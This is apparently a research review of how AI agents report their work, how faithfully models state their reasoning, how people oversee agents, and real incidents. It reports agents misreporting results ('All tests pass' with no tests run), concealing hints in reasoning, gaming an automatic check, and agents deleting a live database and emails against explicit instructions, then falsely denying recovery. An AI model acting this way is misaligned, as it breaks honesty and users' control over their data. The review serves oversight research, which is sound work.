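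Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a language model read each report and list the types of action it implied. They scored the lists from 0 to 1, combining the share of listed actions that were in the log with the share of logged actions that were on the list. The average was 0.20, so they conclude that a reader could recover about a fifth of the log. This score also depends on length. A list of four correct actions, compared with a log of 59, scores 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13.

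Reports left out about as much when the work had gone well as when it hadn't. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so users can't take a sparse report as a sign that the work went badly.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured missing facts instead of missing actions. They wrote 4,799 questions about 37 coding tasks, covering matters such as failures, progress and remaining risks. A language model then answered the questions from different records:

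| What the model could read | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record of the agent's work | 92.7% |

The agents scored 93.6% when the researchers asked them the questions directly. They could supply most of the missing information, but a user has to know what to ask. One agent was working on Django, software for building websites. It found that changing a password and then visiting the site from another device could cause a server error instead of a normal logout for some customised user accounts. Its progress reports didn't explain this, so a user would have had no reason to ask about it.

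When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports without making them longer, scores rose slightly, by about eight points. Mentioning an event without evidence made no detectable difference, but adding evidence about it raised scores by about 19 points over the mention alone. One report, for example, mentioned a test with a "fake psql", but a reader couldn't tell from it which two scripts the agent had written or what each one did.

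### Reports that lean towards the plan

Agents often departed from their plans. In the 2,646 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare a plan with a log, average divergence was 0.36. Divergence did not predict whether the developer later changed the code, so it wasn't a sign of bad work.

Reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. Median repair was zero, and repair was positive in 38.7% of sessions. However, repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Reports were usually closer to the log when agents followed their plans, but tended to be closer to the plan when agents abandoned it.

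Part of this pattern follows from the formulas. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains every step that the report shares with the plan, so repair can't be above zero. More generally, repair can't exceed divergence × |P| / |R|, so its upper limit rises with divergence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich got nearly the same result after controlling for the lengths of the three records, but this doesn't remove the built-in link between repair and divergence. Their better evidence is that reports typically resembled the plan more than the log in the sessions with the most divergence, which doesn't follow from the formulas.

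Misclassified steps could also inflate the effect. The researchers classified plans and reports by their wording, but log entries by the tool and command the agent used. If they classified "update the tests" as running tests in both the plan and the report, they would count the session as showing divergence and repair even if the agent had done exactly what it said.

### "All tests pass"

Some of the agents' claims had no support in their logs. One agent reported "All tests pass", but its log showed that it had only read files and searched the text of the test files, without running any tests. Another agent reported that it had created a pull request, which is a proposal to add changes to a project, but its log contained commands that inspected existing work and none that created anything.

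Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how common such claims were. They had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of these claims, while the person checking accepted 36%. The two agreed on 56%, which gives a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model had found no support for 35.3% of all claims, but because it was so lenient, the researchers treat this as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it. The omission figure remains usable, because a lenient judge would match too many claims to actions and so understate omission.

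### How often reports are wrong

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for misreporting in developers' complaints. In 20,574 sessions, it found 16,118 episodes in which an agent did something the developer objected to. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes, typically by announcing success too early.

This figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how many sessions or reports contained a false claim, and it leaves out misreports that nobody noticed. Misreporting made up a growing share of problems between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of problems fell, so misreports didn't necessarily become more common. The increase in share was not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues looked separately at agents in code editors and agents run from the command line. Some of it may reflect the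 growing use of command-line agents, for which misreporting was a larger share of complaints (27%, compared with 20% in editors).

To estimate how often reports are wrong, researchers have to check them whether or not anyone complained. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did this for 435 reports, each from a different session. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%), and 100 of those contained more than one. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or didn't fully support it, so some of these claims may have been true.

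Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the agent had achieved, often alongside real work:

- An agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". It had sent the changes to the wrong place, so the pull request the user wanted updated was unchanged.
- An agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had checked the previous version.
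- An agent ran a tool that checks code for errors, kept only a line confirming that the check had run, and reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error.

These are harder to spot than the "All tests pass" case, because a user who looks for a successful check in the log will find one. Users sent an average of 4.3 additional messages to sort out each problem. The agents' responses and tool calls took an average of 12.7 minutes, though the median was under six minutes.

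The three studies of real sessions are not independent, because they all use SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers chose to share. Tang and colleagues also used a larger collection, and Yang and colleagues started from Tang and colleagues' data to find the admitted errors they studied. According to *SWE-chat* (2026), the collection grew from 205 to 707 projects between April and September 2026, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%. Figures from the first version may not hold for this wider mix of projects and agents, let alone for agents that shop or book travel.

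### Whether stated reasoning reflects the decision

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the decision. An agent could report its actions accurately and still give unfaithful reasons, for example by saying it chose a hotel for its location when it chose it because of a "recommended" badge.

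No log records the real cause of a decision, so researchers supply a cause themselves. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this approach to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that suggested answers and other biasing cues could change a model's answers without appearing in its explanations.

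Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more complete. Older systems may have done worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mentioned such hints significantly more often than other models did.

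Young tested 12 openly available models on 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models, and also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
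| A hidden label gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% for acknowledging hints in Young's study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the scoring used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second method of scoring the same responses raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. These percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models within one study than for judging how far a user should trust an explanation.

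People who see only the final answer learn much less. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The prompt asked the models to select an answer, not to explain it, so the omissions aren't necessarily concealment. But an agent's final summary could also omit a reason that appears in its reasoning.

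Researchers disagree about what it means when a model's written reasoning omits a hint. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the objection that the reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because the model had limited room to write. The distinction matters for judging the model, but in either case the user doesn't learn what caused the answer.

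The faithfulness of an agent's stated reasoning may also depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task well, but that models can also keep writing long after settling on an answer. If so, the steps an agent shows for a complicated budget may be more trustworthy than its reasons for choosing between two similar hotels. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that models' final answers were less faithful to their reasoning when the models were less certain of the answer, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. It found no consistently clear link between faithfulness and correctness, so a correct answer doesn't show that the stated reasons were the real ones.

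### Making reports easier to check

The simplest remedy is to show users the log. In Xu and colleagues' study, a model that read the terminal text could answer many more questions than one that read only the reports. But the terminal text was almost four times as long as the reports, and in the experiments on oversight, people had trouble using long traces. Most of a log may also be irrelevant to the result. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 web tasks and found that a user needed only about a quarter of an agent's steps to check its answer.

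*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes another remedy, a tool that links an agent's claims to the actions that support them, the files the agent produced and the checks it ran. A user could start from a conclusion in a data analysis, open the chart behind it, and then find the command and data used to make the chart.

Kim and colleagues warn that some parts of this display are more trustworthy than others. Ordinary software copies the records from the session, but a language model decides how to group and link them. A mistaken link could make an unsupported claim look well supported, so users still need to open the records. The records may also be incomplete, because the software that captures an agent's actions can miss some of them. A log with no test run is strong evidence against the claim "All tests pass" only if the log is complete.

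HANSEL, a tool for web agents, shows users the pages an agent relied on. It keeps the filters and search terms the agent used, highlights the evidence and lets users change the settings themselves. Fourteen people checked eight answers, half with HANSEL and half with ordinary source links, and they could read the full trace in both cases. Half the agent's answers were wrong:

| | Source links | HANSEL |
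|---|---|---|
| Average time when people got the answer right | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Right in the end when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Right in the end when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

People were faster and much more confident with HANSEL, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, they reached the right answer in 19 of 28 attempts with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. As with the redesigned Magentic-UI display, better access to evidence saved time but may also have made people overconfident.

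Links work best for claims about actions. A claim that the agent posted a comment needs only a link to the command that posted it. A claim about an outcome needs a link to the check that verified it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking outcome claims when the log contains no such check. This would flag "All tests pass", but it would miss "deployed and healthy" unless the software also detected that the check had covered an older version.

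A language model can make some of these finer comparisons. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims that people had identified, and 9% of its alarms were false. When the researchers simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 21% of its alarms were false. The detector's results are much more encouraging than those of the lenient judge in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, although the detector and the people who labelled the claims may share errors. Yang and colleagues warn that training agents to satisfy an imperfect detector could teach them to evade it.

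Agents could also word their claims more carefully. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung when the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the test and added that startup in the real program "remains to be checked". The user would then have known what to try next, though the researchers have not tested whether such wording changes what people do.

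## Observation and interviews with people who use agents

A report or log helps only if someone reads it. Usage records show what people approve and when they interrupt an agent in ordinary use, but not why. People can explain their reasons in interviews and surveys, but they may misremember how carefully they checked, or describe the care they think they should take rather than the care they took.

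### A thermostat and a spam filter

Researchers studied people living with learning agents well before language-model agents existed. In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people about the Nest, a learning thermostat. Ten of them also kept a diary for three weeks. People generally liked the Nest but found its learning less useful and harder to understand than they had expected. It could detect that someone had turned up the heating, but not why. If someone turned it up for a cold guest one evening, for example, the Nest might treat the change as a new habit. Owners who couldn't tell what it had inferred had trouble correcting it, and some found ways to work around it.

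Some Nest owners didn't understand their thermostats even after they'd had time to learn how they worked. Maes and Kozierok had hoped that users would use the time an agent took to learn gradually to come to understand it.

*Awareness, Training and Trust in Interaction with Adaptive Spam Filters* (Cramer, Evers and colleagues, 2009) used observation, interviews and a survey to examine how office workers used and trained their spam filters, and how much they trusted them. These filters learn from the messages people mark as spam. People see the spam that gets through, but they have to open the junk folder to find a real message that the filter has wrongly removed. Someone who never looks there may trust the filter because they don't see its worst mistakes.

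### Approving more and interrupting more

Some of the most detailed records of current agents come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. When Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) appeared in February, Claude Code asked permission before each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. Experienced users did so more often, and they also interrupted the agent more:

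| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise agents. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong.

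The records also fit other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, or may have changed a default setting they disliked. People unhappy with the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session, so the figures may partly reflect who stayed rather than how users changed.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and in another 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. Anthropic doesn't report whether these shares change with users' experience. If experienced users are mainly less patient with slow runs, their higher interruption rate is weak evidence of closer oversight.

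Supervision may also be easier in this setting than in many others. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user could often stay and watch, and software is easier to test before release than legal or medical work. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, used a model to read the sessions and estimate who made the decisions. It estimated that users made about 70% of decisions about what to do but only 20% of decisions about how to do it. A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. The users best able to judge the agent's work therefore had the most of it to read. Part of this gap comes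 from differences in the work. When Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation and other factors, each step on its five-point scale of expertise added only about 9% more actions, or roughly 41% from novice to expert.

### What an approval rate can show

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't show that. If three requests in every 100 deserve a refusal, someone who reads them all and refuses those three has the same approval rate as someone who refuses three at random.

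Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They may have paid more attention when asked about the whole task than when asked about a single command. But people can reject a good plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rates for plans and single commands don't measure the same kind of care.

To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. Partway through each coding session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

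The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the dangerous request appeared at a random point. If people who clicked quickly got through more requests, they would make up a larger share of those who saw the dangerous request late, and the fall from 17% to 5% would overstate how much any one person's attention declined.

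Anthropic published these results to support a product change. Since August 2026, an automatic check has replaced most permission requests by default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. The company benefits when its agents run longer without stopping, but this doesn't make the figures wrong.

### Repeat reviewers of agents' code

Public code projects provide evidence from outside the companies that make agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The reviews covered about seven months of 2025. These reviewers decide whether a project should accept an agent's work, and may not have given the agent the task themselves. Their reviews changed as they gained experience:

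| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

When Yu and colleagues divided each person's reviews into an earlier and a later period, the rise in approvals was smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half the reviewers (52%) approved more often in the later period, and 28% approved less often.

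Approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Agents weren't submitting smaller changes either, since the median size hardly moved.

Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the best explanation, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (correlation −0.56). They argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect just as closely.

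Both parts of this argument are open to doubt. Reviewers usually have to explain what is wrong when they request changes but may have nothing to add when they approve, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. People who have good reason to trust an agent may also sensibly inspect its work less. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved, and that rising approval would be rational if the code did improve.

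Most of the comments are short, which limits what their wording might add as evidence of reviewers' effort. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which draws on the same collection of pull requests, the median comment had 11 words and 24% had five or fewer. Reviewers also looked for different things, such as naming or tests, so no single measure of wording could track every reviewer's effort.

### Norman's forecast

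Norman expected people to want full reports at first and fewer later, without losing access to them. The rise in automatic approval fits his expectation that they would want fewer later, since people who use an agent more ask to be consulted less.

The first part has less support. The default settings required new users of Claude Code to see every request, so the fact that they did doesn't show that they wanted to. They still chose full automatic approval in about a fifth of their sessions.

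Some early adopters describe the opposite order. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who both built and used systems of several cooperating agents. One said that a business needs transparency before it can rely on such a system for long, but that people deciding whether to adopt one first want proof that it works, and start to demand transparency once they depend on it. Another said that "usually people don't care until it is relevant for them", which tends to be when something has gone wrong.

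Whether someone approves each of an agent's actions also doesn't show whether they read its reports. Someone who turns off permission requests might still read the log every evening. A full test of Norman's forecast would need to follow the same people for several months and record which reports they opened and for how long.

### A laboratory that checks its agents

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, conducted for the research institute Data & Society. Biologists and computer scientists there test whether agents can do ordinary laboratory tasks. They examine the results and logs after each run rather than watching the agents continuously.

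In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the result fell within the permitted range and passed the automatic test. The team found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

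Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four components, and this case needed several of them:

- **Knowledge** of what the agent can do, how it works and where it tends to fail. The scientists also knew the accepted method, so they could recognise a departure from it.
- **Observation** of its steps and assumptions as well as its results. The result alone looked correct.
- **Control** over what it may do, such as which data it can use and which actions need approval.
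- **Intervention** in time to stop, redirect or undo its work.

Passi and Singh found that the makers of the agents they observed focused on intervention, and sometimes control, at the expense of the other two. A pause button is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done, but without that account people may not know when to press the button.

The lead researcher on the laboratory's project had a quick way to check another task, in which an agent labelled when a walking fly's leg was on the ground. The researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should move alternately. If they didn't, the agent was probably using the wrong data. Checking the plot takes far less time than reading a log, but it misses some errors. For example, some programming languages number the first video frame 0 and others 1, and an agent that confuses the two can attach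 every label to the wrong frame while the plot still looks right.

This setting favoured oversight because the team's job was to look for failures. A user who only wanted the average speed of some flies would have had little reason to open the log after seeing a plausible answer.

### What people say they do

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All but one used agents several times a week. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. They aimed to make oversight efficient rather than perfect. For example, some found agents' code hard to review and treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This reduces the amount of code they have to read, but tests can only catch faults they were written to detect.

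Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 69% said they interrupted or redirected an agent during its work, and 52.3% said they checked the result at the end. But 40.2% said they let agents run with little monitoring at least some of the time.

Of the 107 people, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, so at least 24 people claimed close attention without claiming careful reading. Some may count a quick look as close attention, since 31.8% said they checked the file named in the request and 25.2% said they focused on the command or title. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

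People may also overestimate their understanding. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, whereas almost half the interviewees described partial understanding or none. One interviewee understood only the agent's output and "observable things". The two groups aren't directly comparable, but interviewers can expose gaps in understanding by asking follow-up questions, which a survey with fixed answers doesn't allow.

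Ordinary computer users may know little about what agents do with their data. For *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in China who used agents that operate a screen. Many had no clear idea what data the agents collected or shared. Some assumed, without evidence, that companies used their data for training or stored it on remote servers.

These studies are not fully independent of one another. Passi worked on the laboratory study and on the interviews with the 17 developers and the 13 early adopters. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and all 13 early adopters worked for one company. Most of the interview evidence on current agents comes from people who build software for a living.

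### What people say they want

Of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees, four considered agents transparent, three partly so, and six not. Among survey respondents, 27.1% called agents transparent, 62.6% partly transparent and 8.4% not transparent. When asked what they would change, they chose:

| Wish | Share of 107 people |
|---|---|
| Lasting records of what the agent did | 57.9% |
| Finer control over permissions or resources | 56.1% |
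| More transparency about its activity | 47.7% |
| A clearer view of what it accessed | 45.8% |

People can mean very different things by "transparency". Some of Naik and colleagues' interviewees wanted a plain statement of what an agent can't do, so that users don't rely on it too much. Others wanted to see everything the agent knew at each moment so they could find faults. Some wanted code and models that other people could use to reproduce the results, and someone responsible for compliance wanted to trace how the system had used data. A product that satisfies one of these people could disappoint the rest. For example, a log of every message between agents would help a developer find a fault but wouldn't help a new user learn which tasks to avoid.

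Even a good explanation doesn't guarantee trust. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked air traffic controllers to think aloud while watching two agents direct simulated aircraft. Hawk, a rule-based agent, decides one instruction at a time, while Falcon plans for many aircraft together. Both showed which other aircraft had influenced each decision, and Falcon also displayed its plans.

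The controllers found Hawk easier to interpret, but it still confused them at times. Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it at 12 knots. At that speed, the second aircraft would need 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles, the minimum horizontal separation, and the controllers thought Hawk was too cautious. They also didn't understand why Hawk kept giving one aircraft headings when a competent controller would have let it resume its own navigation. They appreciated Falcon's complete plans but said there was a lot to interpret.

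The displays helped the controllers decide whether to trust an agent, and often gave them reasons not to. The controllers judged the agents by the standards of their profession, and lost confidence when an agent repeated a mistake. An agent could be understandable and safe without meeting those standards. These are preliminary findings from simulations, and Procter and colleagues don't report how many controllers took part.

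### Wanting more information and reading less

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% of people said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning, and 57.9% wanted lasting records. These shares add up to exactly 100%, so they don't show that anyone belonged to both groups. The people who skip the reasoning may not be the ones who want more transparency, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

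Some interviewees wanted to see more of what an agent was doing but didn't want to have to follow it closely. One developer wanted a visual map of every place an agent had been in the file system, but said that with three hours to a deadline, "I'm not going to read anything." Another wanted a permanent display of active permissions and how the agent used files, but complained that following its reasoning too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

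These attitudes are compatible if people want a record they can check later, like Norman's bank statements, rather than a running commentary. People also want specific facts, such as which files an agent opened, and a long account of its reasoning may not include them.

Much of what agents produce takes a long time to read. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents worked out which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Few people would spend that long checking such an answer.

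Selective displays may ease the conflict. PrivWeb, the tool that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built after their interviews, pauses an agent before it uses highly sensitive information and marks less sensitive information without interrupting the agent. In a test with 14 people, PrivWeb reduced their sense of privacy risk without requiring more mental effort. The test did not measure whether they noticed an agent's mistakes.

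### Justified trust, fatigue or lack of time

People might check less because the agent has earned their trust, because repeated requests have worn them down, or because they have too much else to do. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | When checking should fall | When it should recover |
|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | After the agent has done similar tasks well | When the task or the model changes, or the agent makes a mistake |
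| Fatigue | As requests accumulate, whatever the agent's record | After a break, or when requests become rarer |
| Lack of time | When a deadline approaches or work piles up | When the workload eases |

Some evidence suggests that users' trust in agents is justified. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably, and 76.6% said they took more care over requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. Anthropic's records of its own staff also include how often the agent succeeded. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's staff may not be typical users because their company makes the agent.

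The clearest sign of fatigue comes from the experiment with paid testers, who refused fewer dangerous commands after many requests. But they missed about 83% of these commands even early in a session, so fatigue can't be the main reason for their failures. Some may never have read the requests, and others may not have recognised the danger. The later drop in refusals could also reflect trust, since 50 harmless requests in a row are some evidence that the next one will be harmless.

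The evidence that people lack time comes partly from what they say, as with the developer who had three hours left. The code reviewers' delays also suggest a lack of time. Their median time from the opening of a pull request to the review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier period to 13.5 hours in the later one. A growing backlog would explain this increase, but so would a decision to leave routine work until later. In either case, the delay doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

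The causes can also reinforce one another. A reliable agent makes many requests that turn out to be harmless, so reading them becomes tedious. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can therefore be harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

Surveys could better separate these causes with a question about each. The question about skipping an agent's reasoning combined time, fatigue and information overload, so the 42.1% who agreed could have had any of these reasons. Even with separate questions, people may not know why their attention slipped.

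Better evidence would link each approval to what happened afterwards. Reviewers' trust is probably justified if they approve more of an agent's code and the rate of later faults stays low, but not if that rate rises with approvals. Researchers would also need to know how long each person looked at a request, how many they had already seen that day, how much other work was waiting and how risky the request was.

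An experiment could add harmless test requests at random points in the sessions of people who had agreed to take part. Random timing would keep fast clickers from distorting the comparison between early and late requests. Researchers could also vary the number of requests separately from the time available, to show whether people miss more because they are tired or because they are in a hurry.

Claude Code's new default also lets researchers test whether fatigue makes users careless, because many users now see far fewer approval requests. If fatigue was the cause, they should read the remaining requests more closely than before. Researchers would have to compare requests of similar risk, since the software returns to manual approval after the automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and those sessions are unlikely to be typical.

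## Reported failures of agents acting for their users

Anthropic's paid testers had little of their own to lose, but other people have lost money or files because of an agent's actions. In a few of these cases, there is enough evidence to work out what the user knew beforehand and what they could see, stop and undo.

### Knight Capital's order router

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, was a rule-based agent that took each customer's order and sent one or more smaller orders to the exchanges to fill it. On August 1, 2012, it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. The details come from an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*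 (2013), the fault built up over nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once a customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which no longer had anything to stop it.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
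4. In late July Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked.

When trading opened, seven of Knight's eight servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to fill customer orders that had already been filled. Unlike the two Amazon sellers, who each didn't know the other's pricing rule, Knight owned every rule involved, but its staff were wrong about which rules one server was running.

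Knight's staff had some warning. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen didn't show limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the position came from.

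The $2 million limit wasn't connected to the router, so exceeding it didn't stop any orders. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router, and its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and Power Peg then started on those servers too.

Knight could not undo the trades. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, and it took its loss on those positions. It later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

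### Replit's coding agent

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with an agent from Replit. He described what he wanted in plain language and the agent wrote the code, a practice called vibe coding. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Replit's website called the platform "the safest place for vibe coding". Lemkin told the agent to observe a code freeze, which meant changing nothing. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

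According to SaaStr's own later account, Lemkin had repeated his instructions many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin also hadn't realised that the development and live versions of the app shared one database, so a command the agent ran during development could destroy real data.

He doesn't seem to have been watching at the time. According to an article reprinted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he returned to the project after ordering the freeze and found the data gone. SaaStr says the agent deleted the data because it "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. That may be the right order of events, but it doesn't explain why empty results led to a deletion.

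The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible. He tried one anyway and wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that "the rollback did work". Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, also contradicted the agent, stating that a rollback includes database changes.

SaaStr describes the agent's false answer as deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The answer may therefore have been a plausible guess. Either way, it could have led Lemkin to abandon recoverable data.

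Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible". Dhaka Stream also quotes him saying that Replit had backups and a one-click restore. According to NDTV, he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, gave the agent access to the documentation, and worked on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking changes. SaaStr welcomed these changes but pointed out that a planning mode still wouldn't enforce a freeze.

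### OpenClaw and Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her main email account. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026).

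Yue had tested the arrangement on a less important inbox, where it worked well for weeks. In posts quoted by Willison (2026), she said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, an agent that reaches this limit compresses the text so that it can continue. Yue believed her instruction was lost during compaction. If the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, it could not have revealed the problem.

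Her explanation is plausible but unproven. When she later asked whether the agent remembered the instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). That reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question told the agent what the instruction had been. The exact text the model received just before the first deletion would be better evidence.

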